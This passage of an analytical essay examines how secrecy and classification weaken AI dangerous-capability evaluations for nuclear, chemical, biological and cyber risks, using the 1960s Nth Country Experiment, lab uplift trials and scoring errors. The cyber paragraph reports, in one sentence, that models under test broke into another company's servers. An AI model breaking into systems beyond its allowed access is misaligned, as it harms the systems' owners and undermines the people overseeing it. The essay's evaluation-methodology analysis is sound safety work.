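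Even so, Ho and Berg thought Anthropic was largely right to tighten its safeguards for Opus 4. The tests gave no strong evidence that the model could help amateurs build a weapon, but they made it plausible, and nobody could rule it out. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) draws a more restrictive lesson from similar doubts, asking policymakers to develop tests with clear controls and realistic conditions, and not to rely on or require tests that lack sound theory or method. The disagreement is about who bears the burden of acting cautiously on weak evidence, since a company can take it on itself but a government imposes it on everyone.

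SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* accepts that trials with people provide the strongest evidence and defends written tests as a useful level below them. Written tests are cheaper and faster, so a company can run a question set on every new model and keep the slow trials for occasional checks. But the trials have to happen often enough to show whether the test results are still meaningful, and there has been no published laboratory trial on the scale of Active Site's since the summer of 2025.

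### The Nth Country Experiment

One test of dangerous knowledge, which did not involve AI, covered material that evaluators normally leave out. In the spring of 1964 the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory at Livermore, California, which designed American nuclear weapons, began the Nth Country Experiment. Few countries had nuclear weapons at the time, and officials wanted to know how easily the next one, the "Nth", could acquire them. Fulton's *Briefing on Nth Country Study*, a State Department memorandum, describes the question as whether the open literature would substantially help such a country.

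Three physicists with PhDs took the test, which was to produce a weapon design on paper. They worked part-time from published sources. Gizmodo's *The U.S. Government Just Declassified Cold War-Era Docs About DIY Nukes* describes them as fresh out of school, with no prior knowledge of the subject.

The graders knew the real answers. W. J. Frank, who edited the laboratory's *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (1967), was an experienced weapons designer. According to the encyclopaedia article *Nth Country Experiment*, he told two of the physicists that their design was comparable to the bomb used on Hiroshima. Fulton's memorandum calls the design workable. According to the National Security Archive, which collects declassified documents, the official conclusion was that a government with nuclear ambitions and limited resources could develop a "credible" weapon.

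This test design has several strengths. The physicists attempted the design problem itself, so nobody had to guess from scores on easier questions whether they could solve it. The graders kept the restricted knowledge to themselves. One success was enough, because the aim was to find out whether the task was possible. If the three physicists had failed, though, the laboratory would have learned only that these three could not do it in the time they had.

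The experiment had no comparison group. Its participants were trained physicists, so it is weak evidence about novices. It covered design but not obtaining the material or building the device.

The experiment also shows that secrecy can extend to the answers as well as the answer key. A later publication by the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory lists the physicists' December 1966 report as Secret Restricted Data, although they had started with only open sources. One of them, Robert Selden, later joined the laboratory's weapon design group and, after almost half a year there, wrote an epilogue about the experiment, having seen it from both sides as few people have. Even a heavily redacted summary took decades to become public.

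A modern version would replace the physicists with a model, or with people using one, and keep the cleared graders. NNSA's work with Claude may have included a test like this, but the agency has published too little to tell.

### How much the missing part matters

One view is that the gaps in open tests matter very little, because lack of knowledge is not what stops attackers. A would-be nuclear attacker needs fissile material, and a would-be biological attacker needs a laboratory and hands-on experience. This is a strong argument because every step in an attack must succeed. If someone has a one in a thousand chance of obtaining fissile material, then completely mastering the secret design details that the test left out can't raise their overall chance of success above 0.1%.

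The Nth Country article adds that basic design questions rarely held back nuclear programmes after the first ones. In the Active Site trial, both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. This fits the idea that novices mainly needed to see how the work is done.

The opposing view is that the test omits the questions whose answers informed people consider most useful to an attacker. Evaluators remove a question because an expert thinks the answer would help an attacker, or because the government thinks so and has classified it.

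But information can be useful even if lacking it isn't the main obstacle. Governments also classify material out of caution or habit, and a test loses little by omitting a secret if not knowing it no longer slows anyone down. The selection argument is a reason to worry about the untested material, but it doesn't show that an AI's help with that material would be decisive.

Hands-on skill may also be a smaller obstacle than people say. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, object to treating it as a single thing. They estimate that a beginner can learn manual techniques in weeks without supervision and in days with it, but that learning to adapt a procedure to local conditions takes months or years, and learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years. They argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills. The Active Site trial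 partly supports them. More than half of the novices without AI learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard, but far fewer assembled the DNA or produced the virus.

If Jia and colleagues are right, the danger is greater than the sceptics think, but secrecy may hide less of it, because an unclassified test can examine a route that needs only basic skills and published methods. How dangerous a model is and how much the restrictions conceal are separate questions that are easy to confuse.

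Much depends on who the attacker is. For a lone amateur seeking a nuclear weapon, the sceptics are right that secret design knowledge hardly matters. A government that already has material, money and engineers can probably reach a design anyway, as three part-time physicists did in the 1960s. A model would mainly save it time, but an open test can't measure how much. For biology, the materials are a lower barrier, and a model's help with expert judgement could matter to a trained person with bad intentions. Most of the trials recruited novices, who are the least likely to benefit from such help.

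### Four fields compared

The table is a rough judgement of where the restrictions weaken the results most. It compares how much the restrictions hide, not which weapon is worst.

| Field | What a shareable test leaves out | Closest check on real performance | Damage from restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Much of weapon design | Cleared experts judging a design on paper | Large for design, small for a lone attacker without material |
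| Chemical | Some defence research and production technology | Experts judging written plans | Moderate |
| Biological | Hazardous details, most of them unclassified | Laboratory trials with harmless organisms | Moderate, and partly a matter of choice |
| Cyber | Unpatched flaws, government tools and targets | Attacks on practice systems | Small for measuring skill, larger for judging the government's threshold |

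The restrictions weaken nuclear tests the most, because the law keeps out weapon design, the central subject, and no harmless exercise can replace it. The Amazon study's nuclear scenario was a smuggling plot in which success meant acquiring and transferring nuclear material. Its budget was $75,000, compared with $7,500 in the other fields. Experts gave the plans made with AI an average success chance of about 8%, but this estimate covers smuggling and not weapon design.

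Anthropic had experts and non-specialist teams examine the chemistry abilities of Claude Mythos 5, a model from June 2026. The experts rated its help at or near the level of a specialist, higher than the typical rating for biology. It also helped non-experts significantly more than the internet alone. The resulting plans were plausible on paper, but the step to production was the weak point, because they relied on untested physics and ran into problems of scale that the model could not solve. The model also made arithmetic errors and stated invented quantities as confidently as sourced ones.

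Anthropic and Amazon reached different conclusions about chemistry, but both may be right because they tested different models and used different kinds of non-experts. Anthropic's non-experts had PhDs, while Amazon's had taken as little as one college course.

Biology is the only one of the three weapons fields in which researchers have observed many people doing laboratory work. This was possible because working with harmless organisms takes much the same techniques as working with dangerous ones. These studies give tests of biological knowledge a partial check on predictive validity that tests of nuclear knowledge lack. The restrictions in biology are also easier to relax, because a biosecurity group that withholds its questions can show them to another group without any change in the law.

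Cyber tests can come closest to real conditions, because the model attacks a practice network and testers can see whether it gets in. Real incidents can also provide evidence, as when models under test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026. A single break-in shows that a model is capable of one. A failure is weaker evidence that it isn't, because a practice network leaves out the defenders, targets and unknown flaws of a real attack, and a model that fails on one network may succeed on another. In this field, secrecy mainly hides how the government uses such results to make a decision.

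### Faults that would remain without secrecy

The restrictions keep nuclear tests from covering weapon design. They also keep some qualified people from reading the questions, replies and answer keys, so outsiders can't find mistakes in the keys, and two laboratories can't grade the same replies and compare results.

Many weaknesses would remain without the restrictions. Nobody could compare scores with real attacks, trials would still be small, and models would change before trials could finish. Bean and colleagues found weak evidence of validity even in ordinary benchmarks, which contain no restricted material.

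Poor elicitation would also remain. Elicitation means drawing out a model's full ability through better prompts, tools, repeated attempts and more time. In the Active Site trial, the people with AI had four hours of training, and 40% of them never showed the model a photograph of their work, although it could have examined one. Those who used the models more did no better at growing cells. In the computer-based study, the models alone often did better than the novices using them.

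Some participants use AI badly, and whether that makes a trial's result wrong depends on what the trial is meant to measure. Their results belong in an estimate of what a typical novice would achieve today, but they make the trial underestimate the worst that could happen, because one skilful user is enough to cause it. Hong and colleagues warn against reading their result as a worst case. Anthropic tried to test how much users hold the model back by having Mythos Preview write the virology procedure on its own, with extra tools. Its five attempts averaged 4.0 critical errors, against 4.3 for the people using it, so the users were not holding it back much on that task.

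Scoring can mislead even when everyone involved can read the answer key. On a long virology task with a warning level of 0.80, Mythos Preview scored 0.81 and the newer Mythos 5 scored 0.77, apparently because it wrote shorter answers and skipped small steps that earned marks under the grading guide. Anthropic read the answers and did not treat the drop as a real loss of ability. It also found that a few faulty tool calls had slightly affected its earlier scores for another model, Claude Opus 4.8, and corrected them. A company that received only "0.77, below threshold" from a classified test could not have identified either problem.

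Secrecy makes faults of this kind harder to find and slower to repair, even though it does not cause them.

Weak elicitation also undermines the calculation at the start of this section. The range of 56% to 76% assumed that the 70% on the tested part was the model's real ability. If better prompts and tools would have raised it to 85%, the range for the whole task becomes 68% to 88%, and the model's real ability could be well above the apparent upper limit of 76%. The evaluators could have found this error without a clearance, because it was in the 80% of the task they were allowed to test.
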